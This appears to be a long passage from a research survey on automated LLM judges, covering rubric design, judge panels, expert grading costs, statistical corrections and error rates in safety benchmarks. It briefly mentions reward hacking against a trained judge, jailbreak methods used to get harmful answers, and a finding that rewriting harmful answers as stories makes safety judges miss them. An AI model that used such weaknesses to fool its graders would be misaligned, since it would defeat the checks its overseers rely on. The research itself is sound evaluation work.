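Judges may disagree about a criterion because its wording is unclear, in which case rewriting it might help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read the judges' reasons and rewrite the criteria that split them most often. As a control, they had it rewrite an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

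The table shows the results on SummEval, the set of human-graded news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders, and Kendall's tau measures how similarly two graders rank the summaries.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
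| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another but not with the experts. This is probably because the rewriting model had to pick one reading of an unclear criterion with no information about which reading the experts intended. For the PSA rubric, it might rewrite "recommends a test every two years" to exclude conditional advice. All five judges would then fail the hedged answer, and their agreement would look like accuracy. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and human grades or the original instructions to settle what they mean.

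The same procedure produced no gain on HealthBench. That was a weaker test, because the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the cases.

Some wording problems have an obvious fix. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting of a question should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. Rewording the criterion as a positive statement might well prevent this error.

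A finer scale can also make a rubric harder to apply. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, grade students' short science answers. Its agreement with the human grades (kappa) was 0.51 with two categories, "correct" and "incorrect", but 0.34 with five, which included "partially correct" and "irrelevant". The model often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers.

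Who writes a rubric seems to matter more than its format. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with rubrics written by people than with rubrics the judges had written themselves. The people wrote their rubrics without seeing either answer, so they couldn't have tailored the criteria to the pair.

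The same models did the checking in both conditions, so the difference must come from what people put into the rubrics. Much of this was never stated in the request. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them, and a model can easily check for them once somebody has listed them. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too, and the mixed results on LongJudgeBench showed that even good rubrics don't help everywhere. But a human-written rubric can correct for a model's missing knowledge and its bias toward polished answers, while a model-written rubric is likely to reproduce both problems.

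### A judge trained on expert ratings

Training a model to grade doesn't guarantee that it will grade well. In the RAND study, Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading, had an error of 0.346 on HarmBench, compared with 0.098 for GPT-4.1 using the same rubric. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the older, weaker model that Prometheus was built on.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a more promising attempt, using the expert-rated philosophical critiques in LMCA. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. The model assigns a probability to each digit, and its rating is the probability-weighted average of the digits. Training shifts the probabilities towards the expert's rating but also gives some credit to nearby digits, because the expert isn't certain either. The method needs only ratings,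 which experts can produce much faster than full explanations.

Before training, the model rated 29% of the 58 nearly worthless model-written critiques at 0.9 or more, and their average rating was 0.72. After training, it rated none of them that high. In ranking critiques, the trained model closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, and it improved in all five splits of the data into training and test sets.

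Longer training may help more. In one of the five divisions, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the standard three passes through the data, and to 0.053 after twelve. The longer run also improved the judge's ratings of critiques translated into Mandarin, whereas shorter training had made them worse in two divisions.

The gains persisted after paraphrasing, but the way the dataset was built probably made them larger. Cooper and colleagues chose many of LMCA's model-written critiques because their best judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the worthless ones are more likely to fool a judge than most bad critiques are. On a random sample of bad critiques, the original model would probably have done better than the 29% suggests, with less room for training to improve it. The researchers think the effect is fairly weak, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen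 in particular.

Another possibility is that the judge could have learned to mark down anything that argues the way a model does, because most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak. The paraphrases can't rule this out, and it would also eliminate the high ratings for worthless critiques. One could test this by checking whether the trained judge still gives high ratings to *good* critiques by models.

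Training also replaces the judge's preferences with the rater's, which for LMCA are mostly Emery Cooper's. This is a clear improvement when the issue is an error of logic, but may not be when it is a clash of values. For example, a judge trained on the ratings of a physician who favours PSA screening would learn to rate objections to screening as weak.

The researchers hope to train other models by rewarding them when such a judge rates their arguments highly. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because a model can earn the reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. Finding no overrated critiques in a test of 58 worthless ones offers little protection, because the judge could still overrate up to about 5% of such critiques. Even if the true rate were 1%, a model that wrote 100,000 worthless critiques during training would get high ratings for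 about 1,000 of them, and training would reinforce whatever those had in common.

### Grading with rated examples

Instead of training a judge, researchers can put a few expert-rated examples in its prompt, which takes fewer resources. Cooper and colleagues do this to grade new arguments. If a position in LMCA already has three rated critiques, they ask one model to write a fourth. A second model then rates the new critique, using the rubric and the three rated critiques. The researchers describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. In their earlier work, examples also got judges to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of the mistakes judges made after little reasoning.

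Rated examples can help with all three kinds of failure. Suppose a physician gave 0.9 to a hedged PSA answer and 0.4 to a blunt "yes". A judge could infer from this that conditional advice can earn high marks and that confidence alone doesn't. If the hedged answer included the figure of 456, the judge would have that figure too. But the examples would also pass on to the judge the physician's view of a disputed question, as training would.

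*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, combines the two approaches. Its judge receives experts' assessments as examples, along with an expert rubric of 15 to 40 weighted items for each task.

Examples help some judges more than others. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on student essays. For one essay task, the study added three rated examples and some background to rubrics that each covered a single quality. GPT-4o's rank agreement with human graders rose on all five qualities, for example from 0.497 to 0.544 for organisation. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on organisation fell from 0.547 to 0.529, and it fell similarly on two other qualities. On the same essays, cutting a larger set of examples to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on overall quality from 0.437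 to 0.387.

The source of the examples probably matters too. In the RAND study, DSPy also put graded examples in the prompt, but they came from the artificial answers, and it often did worse than a prompt with no examples.

### Do panels of judges help?

Averaging the marks of several judges cancels errors that differ between them, such as one judge's harshness and another's leniency. It can't cancel errors they share. If *n* judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors correlate at *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

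*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine uncorrelated judges count as nine independent judges. As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between judges, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges count as no more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2%. On another, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

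Stronger judges can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but scored slightly lower, at 91.5%, because the added voters were weaker. On a second set of pairs, where the leading models did much worse, the mixed panel scored higher.

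These were all choices between fixed options, and the evidence on free-form text is more favourable to panels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that panels picked out poor texts better than a single model did, but that panels of cheap models agreed less with developers' careful judgements than panels of leading models did. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law essays, takes the median mark of three judges from different developers. It cites an earlier study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. The study measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more, and the models in that comparison had the full grading context.

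Pooling may help more with exam marks because judges differ in severity, and a median evens that out. It does much less to correct errors of substance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which another automated grader was confident but wrong. The median of three model judges gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. Some of those answers may not have been wrong, since four graders that agree against a human label occasionally have the better answer. On a contested question, the vote alone can't show whether the graders or the human label is right.

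A panel's disagreements may therefore be more useful than its verdicts, because they identify answers that a person should look at. A single judge can provide a similar signal if it grades the same answer several times. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each student answer and accepted the grade only if enough of the runs agreed. With two possible grades, the strictest threshold raised accuracy from 77% to 81% and left 14% of the answers for people to grade. With five possible grades, it raised accuracy only from 59% to 64% and left 46% for people to grade.

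## What expert grading costs and how much of it is needed

Referring answers that an automated judge is unsure about to people only helps if someone can find and pay enough qualified graders. Few benchmark papers publish their grading costs, but some give enough detail to estimate them.

### What projects have spent

For LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a rating takes 5 to 15 minutes when both texts are short. At that pace, the 2,140 ratings in the August 2026 version would take about 180 to 535 hours. The total could well be higher, since some of the positions are essays of many pages. Four people also discussed about 50 of the critiques for seven or eight hours, which added around 30 hours of expert time, or over half an hour per critique.

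Mathematical proofs take longer to grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests automated grading of university-level proofs, used more than 1,000 hours of work from 48 experts. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and marked the location of errors, and a third settled disagreements.

OpenAI's test of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), probably had the highest grading costs. Experienced professionals compared models' work with a human expert's. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time needed to do the task, and cost $86 at median US wages. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three graders reviewed each attempt, so grading one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about $170,000 at $86 each. Later reviews of the same task were presumably faster, which would lower the total, but the researchers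 say median wages understate what such experienced people charge.

RealDeepResearch, one of the six datasets in LongJudgeBench, is at the other extreme. Chen and colleagues report spending about $2,260 on 640 research reports averaging 10,000 tokens, or roughly $3.50 per report. Two annotators scored each report, so each reading cost less than $1.80. Reading 10,000 tokens properly takes about half an hour, so annotators who did that would have earned around $3.50 an hour. At $20 an hour, they would have had about five minutes for each report.

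The paper calls the pay fair, so the annotators probably didn't read every report in full. The instructions didn't require them to check every fact. They scored logical structure, presentation and signs of bias, and their averaged scores were fairly reliable (an intraclass correlation of 0.76). These scores may be enough to test whether a judge can identify a well-organised report, but not whether it can detect an incorrect trial figure.

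Pay rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised for AI training work in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |

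Rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. Individual adverts go higher, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found that rate offered to civil rights attorneys. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, claimed an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). These rates are all for AI training work in general, and a developer presumably pays the platform's fee on top.

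Expert grading is also a recurring cost. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, points out that a benchmark's makers gradually lose access to the experts who graded the first models. New experts would grade somewhat differently, so adding a model fairly can mean repeating the whole study.

### A budget for one pass rate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's medical answers an expert would pass. For a 95% margin of error of *E*, the number of graded answers needed is

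*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the pass rate. The requirement is largest at *p* = 0.5, the usual assumption when nobody knows the rate in advance. The table assumes 30 minutes per answer and $100 an hour.

| Margin of error | Graded answers | Expert hours | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 48 | $4,800 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 192 | $19,200 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 534 | $53,400 |
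| ±1 point | 9,604 | 4,802 | $480,200 |

Halving the margin quadruples the cost. If the pass rate is near 90%, a margin of 3 points takes only 384 answers. Estimating the difference between two models to within 3 points takes more. If each model gets separate questions, experts would have to grade about 4,270 answers for $213,000. If both get the same questions and their pass/fail results differ on 20% of them, 854 questions are enough, and grading both sets of answers costs about $85,000.

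Grading the same answer again adds less information than grading a new one. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model cover only 220 tasks, and comparisons on the same task are likely to be correlated because some tasks are harder than others. If that correlation were 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would give about as much information as 580 independent ones. A developer with plenty of questions should therefore usually buy one grade per answer, plus enough second grades to measure expert agreement.

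The margin of error accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for a grader's general strictness when one person does all the grading, or for any mistakes the experts share.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

In the RAND study, a model judge graded 48 biology answers for 16 cents. A developer can use prediction-powered inference (PPI) to combine cheap grades like these with a small number of expert grades.

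In a hypothetical example, a judge grades 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 80%. Experts and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge passes 162 of these (81%) and the experts pass 140 (70%), so the judge's pass rate is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 from 80 gives a corrected pass rate of 69%.

In general, if the judge alone grades *N* answers, and both the judge and experts grade *n* others, the estimate is

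(1/*N*) Σ judge + (1/*n*) Σ (expert − judge)

The first sum is over the *N* answers, and the second is over the *n*. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second term measures the judge's average error and removes it. Its variance is

Var(judge)/*N* + Var(expert − judge)/*n*

A large *N* makes the first term tiny. The second term is small if the judge's errors are rare or consistent. For example, if the judge scored every answer one point too high, correcting it would take almost no expert grades.

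If the judge wrongly passed 26 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 4, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of ±5.2 points. The experts' 200 grades alone would give a margin of ±6.4 points. The judge's uncorrected score has a margin of only ±0.8 points, but it is biased upward.

A tuned version of PPI takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' plain pass rate, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so in principle the estimate is never worse than using the experts alone. With unlimited free judge grades, tuned PPI multiplies the value of each expert grade by

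1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. The table applies this to the $53,400 budget.

| Correlation with experts | Best-case gain | Expert grades needed for ±3 points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 | 971 | $48,600 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 683 | $34,100 |
| 0.85 | 3.6 | 296 | $14,800 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 104 | $5,200 |

An automated judge can agree with experts as well as they agree with each other and still save little expert grading. For pass/fail grades, Cohen's kappa is about the same as the correlation between the judge's and expert's grades when their pass rates are similar. GPT-4.1's kappa of about 0.6 with individual experts on PRBench would therefore give a gain of around 1.6. Its macro F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42, for a gain of only 1.2. These figures are for decisions on single criteria, and the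 correlation may be higher for whole scores.

Expert disagreement also limits the savings. An ideal judge's *r*² equals the correlation between two experts, so its gain is 1/(1 − that correlation). LMCA's estimated ceiling of 0.85 on *r* implies that, with a perfect judge, each expert rating would be worth at most 3.6 ratings without a judge. For HealthBench, where the kappa between physicians is just under 0.4, the limit is about 1.7. Contested questions therefore tend to need more expert grades even when the judge is excellent.

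An older alternative to PPI estimates how often the judge passes good answers and fails bad ones, then uses those two rates to correct its overall pass rate. In the invented example, the judge passed 136 of the 140 good answers and failed 34 of the 60 bad ones, which gives a corrected rate of 68%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and derives conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly lower variance.

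### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ask in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how much expert grading any such correction could save when the judge is no better than the model it grades. They assume that experts grade a random sample pass/fail, that these grades count as the truth, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. They prove that when the judge also grades pass/fail, no method can beat tuned PPI unless it uses information about the individual questions.

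Their main theorem covers a judge whose rate of agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate. In that case *r*² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2. The developer still needs at least half as many expert grades as before, however many answers the judge grades.

This is because such a judge makes at least as many errors as the model. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and three judges each agree with the experts on 90 of the 100 answers.

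| The judge's 10 errors | Correlation with experts | Best-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 10 bad answers | none | 1.0 |
| Passes 5 bad answers and fails 5 good ones | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Catches every bad answer but also fails 10 good ones | 0.67 | 1.8 |

Even the third judge, which has the most useful pattern of errors, is wrong on half of the answers it fails, so experts must still find out how many of those failures are real. As the model's pass rate approaches 100%, the gain from a judge like this approaches 2 but never reaches it. The table also shows that 90% agreement alone is a poor guide to how much a judge will save.

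The experiments gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the best possible gain stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where answers are free text and GPT-4 was the judge, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

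The theoretical maximum gain rises as the judge improves relative to the model. It is 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and 8 if it makes a quarter as many. The actual gain can be much lower. In the invented PPI example, the judge makes half as many errors as the model, but the gain is only about 1.65.

The bound needn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, or when the judge has help. Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o an expert's reference answers to finance questions it had answered wrongly, which raised its kappa on those questions to 0.83. A correlation that high would reduce the number of expert grades needed by a factor of about 3.2. The test used pairwise comparisons and excluded unclear cases, so the reduction would probably be smaller for ordinary answers.

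The bound also depends on the pass rate, not directly on how advanced the model is. A leading model might pass only 55% of a very hard test. The theorem would then not cover a judge with 80% agreement, though the general limit of 1/(1 − *r*²) would still hold. A developer who accepts some bias can avoid both limits by trusting the judge, but then has no guarantee that the score is right.

### Where to spend the experts' time

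Some of the budget has to go to random audits of each model's answers. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by just as much. A correction estimated on an old model may therefore be wrong for a new one.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tests financial models built by AI agents, gives an idea of what an audit can detect. Three experts labelled 460 cases, and the judge matched their consensus on 86.7%, compared with 89.4% agreement between experts. It scored 7.1% of cases too high and 6.2% too low. If these were pass/fail grades, the judge's net bias would be 0.9 points, with a margin of about ±3.3. An audit of this size would detect the 11-point bias in the invented example, but couldn't determine which of two models was better if they scored one point apart.

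Experts who review only the answers that an automated judge grades with low confidence will miss its high-confidence errors. If the judge grades 9,000 of 10,000 answers with high confidence and wrongly passes 5% of those, the score is 4.5 percentage points too high, and reviewing the other 1,000 answers would not reveal this.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise in which every answer has some chance of expert review, but uncertain answers have a higher chance. If an expert corrects the score of an answer that had a one-in-five chance of review, that correction gets five times the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best review probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer, and the most uncertain answers always go to an expert.

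They also work out how many answers experts should grade when the judge can't tell which ones are hard. The best share is

√[(*c*/*C*) × *D*/(*V* − *D*)]

where *c* and *C* are the costs of a judge's grade and an expert's, *D* is the average squared difference between the two grades, and *V* is the variance of the expert grades. In the invented example, *D* is 0.15 and *V* is 0.21. If a judge's grade costs 5 cents and an expert's $50, experts should grade 5% of the answers. If *D* is nearly as large as *V*, or larger, the judge isn't worth using and experts should grade everything.

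In one test, reviewing answers more often when the judge was uncertain about them reached a given precision with about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have needed. The expensive grader in that test was another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a human expert. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing answers by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the judge's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers. A developer without a judge whose uncertainty estimates predict its errors loses little by sampling at random.

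Another reason to spend expert time on borderline answers is to find out what the experts disagree about. HealthBench physicians split most often on these answers, so one more pass-or-fail grade settles little. A discussion like LMCA's, or the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues propose, would reveal more about the disagreement.

Rubrics and reference answers cost more at the start, but a developer can reuse them for every later model. Writing 1,067 questions with reference answers would cost $106,700 at $100 an hour, if each took about an hour as in BFF-Bench. That is twice the cost of having experts grade one model's answers directly. Suppose the references raised a judge's correlation with experts from 0.60 to 0.85. The audit for each model would then need 387 fewer expert grades, saving about $19,000. These savings would cover the cost of the references by the sixth model, which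 a developer testing a new version every month would reach within half a year. A university group testing three models once would not recover the cost.

That calculation assumes the reference answers stay correct. A reference answer that followed the American Cancer Society's advice on PSA screening would have needed rewriting in November 2026. For questions like this, it is probably better to pay physicians first for a few hours to decide how to treat conditional advice than to pay for a thousand grades from people who each apply a different rule.

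## How grading errors change the results of safety benchmarks

A typical safety benchmark sends a model harmful requests and reports the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful. This harm rate depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the model's behaviour. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, the safer model can look more dangerous.

### How a safer model can get a worse score

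Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. Low sensitivity means many false negatives (harmful answers marked harmless), and low specificity means many false positives (harmless answers marked harmful). The benchmark reports

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

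Suppose a cautious model gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests. It usually answers the rest at length, explaining the topic and its dangers but leaving out anything that would help someone cause harm. These answers can resemble harmful ones, so the judge correctly labels only 80% of them as harmless (its specificity). A blunter model gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests and refuses the rest in one sentence. The judge correctly labels 95% of these refusals as harmless. For both models, it correctly labels 90% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity).

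| Per 1,000 answers | Cautious model | Blunter model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 100 |
| Harmful answers the judge flags | 45 | 90 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags | 190 | 45 |
| Observed harm rate | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| Share of flagged answers that are harmful | 19% | 67% |

The cautious model is half as harmful, but its observed harm rate is much higher. If everything else stays the same, the cautious model looks worse whenever the judge's specificity on its answers is below about 90.5%.

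The models' order can't reverse if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on both. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general result that the observed difference then equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for both models, the 5-point gap would shrink to 3.5 points but still favour the cautious model. Equal error rates are doubtful, though, when one model hedges and the other doesn't.

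False positives matter most when harm is rare, because nearly all the answers are then harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

### Correcting the harm rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

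This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and is the older alternative to PPI. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. For the cautious model, it gives (0.235 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 5%, which is the correct rate.

The correction needs each model's own error rates. If a developer measured the judge's errors only on the blunter model and used them for both, the correction would widen the gap in the wrong direction, giving corrected rates of 21.8% for the cautious model and 10% for the blunter one.

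*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's grades made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

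The interval was so wide because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on those answers added up to only 1.09. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, which makes the denominator zero, and near that point a small error in either rate greatly changes the result.

When harmful answers are rare, a small error in the estimate of even a good judge's specificity can badly distort the corrected harm rate. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 5.85% of answers. The corrected rate is 2.2% if the developer overestimates specificity by one percentage point, and negative if the developer underestimates it by one point. Estimating specificity to within a point takes about 1,800 harmless answers with human labels. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model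 to search police crash reports, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

Correcting for judge errors can't help if the judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known problem types, so the measured harm rate of zero was not evidence of safety.

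### Do safety judges do no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected answers from four open models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers sent some requests directly and used several methods of getting past refusals for others. Of the 6,642 labelled answers, the researchers labelled 2,370 and contractors who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. A check of 90 contractor labels found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

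The researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of four judges designed for safety grading on a subset of 2,746 answers. Half of the answers were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the four judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Adjusting the cut-off for "harmful" wouldn't have helped much. On one model's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on how the researchers obtained the answers.

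On several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong. When three judges all misclassified an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind is therefore unlikely to fix these errors.

Grading errors can change which testing method seems to expose the most harm. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers allowed for false positives. This can happen because tests commonly count a request as a failure if the judge flags any of the model's answers to it. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to the same request has a 63% chance of failing.

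The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. The correction removes false positives but doesn't add the harmful answers the judge missed. For the cautious model in the invented example, it would give 4.5% instead of 5%.

### Where hedged answers fall

The human labels used a five-point scale:

| Level | What the model does | Counts as |
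|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses openly and explains why | Harmless |
| 2 | Seems to engage, but redirects or avoids complying | Harmless |
| 3 | Gives some relevant information with major caveats or gaps | Harmful |
| 4 | Mostly complies, with doubts or disclaimers | Harmful |
| 5 | Complies fully | Harmful |

Hedged answers can fall on either side of the line between harmless and harmful. Suppose someone asks for a leaflet that falsely tells men PSA tests cause cancer. An answer that describes how such leaflets mislead people would probably be level 2. One that contains two paragraphs of the leaflet, with a warning that they are false, would be level 3. An answer that quotes typical lines from such a leaflet to rebut them could reasonably be graded at either level, and the choice changes the harm rate.

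The data don't establish that hedging caused the judges' poor results. The most common label was level 1, an open refusal rather than a hedged answer, and each level up to 5 had fewer answers than the one before. Some of the level 1 answers may have been irrelevant or garbled, since the scale has no separate level for those.

### Why the result may not apply to ordinary answers

People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers filtered the answers this way because most attempts produced obvious refusals, and labelling those would have used up their budget. But StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the sample, so these answers were probably harder than usual for the other judges to grade too.

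Such a filter can have a large effect. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 400 of 10,000 harmless answers, so its specificity is 96%. A second judge wrongly flags 500 of the same 10,000, including 250 that the first judge also wrongly flagged. Testing the first judge only on those 500 answers would give a specificity of 50%. The filter also removes harmful answers that the second judge missed, which may make the first judge's sensitivity look too high. *Counting the Uncounted* points out that error rates measured on flagged items apply only to flagged items.

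The paper calls the filtered sample relatively balanced and says that 78% of the answers were harmful and 22% harmless. Its counts show the reverse, with 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because they fit the fall in numbers from level 1 to level 5. By those counts, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the answers it flagged. This is strong evidence against relying on its flags in this kind of test, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

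The researchers instead attribute the judges' failures to an unpredictable mix of text distorted by jailbreaks, differences in how models write, and some subjects being harder to judge. Distorted text can't be the whole explanation, because the HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, which used no jailbreak. The filter may account for some of the remaining failures.

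The same judges did far better on a different sample. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested the HarmBench judge and a version of LlamaGuard 3 on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and found accuracies of 83% and 92%. Those figures may be somewhat inflated, because some judges could have been trained on similar data. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1 also had a low error, 0.098, on HarmBench's own labels. "Near chance" therefore fairly describes these four judges on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, but not safety judges in general.

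The labels also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to help, even if its instructions would have failed, so they measured compliance rather than danger. A judge that graded answers by whether they would help someone cause harm would sometimes disagree with the labels without being wrong. Measuring compliance shows whether the model's refusal training worked, while measuring how much an answer would help someone cause harm is closer to measuring the risk.

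A judge may not follow the preferred definition of safety even when its prompt includes that definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe.

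The coin-flip paper also proposes a benchmark limited to the 41 requests on which judges did best, where average accuracy was 70%. Some of the improvement probably comes from using the same data to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. The selection also changes what the benchmark measures. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the paper suggests, the selection would tend to drop propaganda requests. A model that readily wrote propaganda but refused violent requests would then look safer than it is.

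### Apologies and storytelling

A judge can also have different error rates on two models because the models write in different styles. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the same 100 answers as bullet points, news reports or stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 99% to 100% of answers. The table gives each judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it marked as harmless.

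| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one changes the false negative rate by 2 points, so WildGuard's increase comes from five answers. The HarmBench judge's increase comes from 12 and is harder to dismiss as chance. Its false positive rate also fell, from 22% to 14%, so it flagged fewer answers, both harmful and harmless, when they were written as stories. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful, the harm rate measured with this judge would be 28.6% for answers in the original style and 19.0% for the same answers written as stories.

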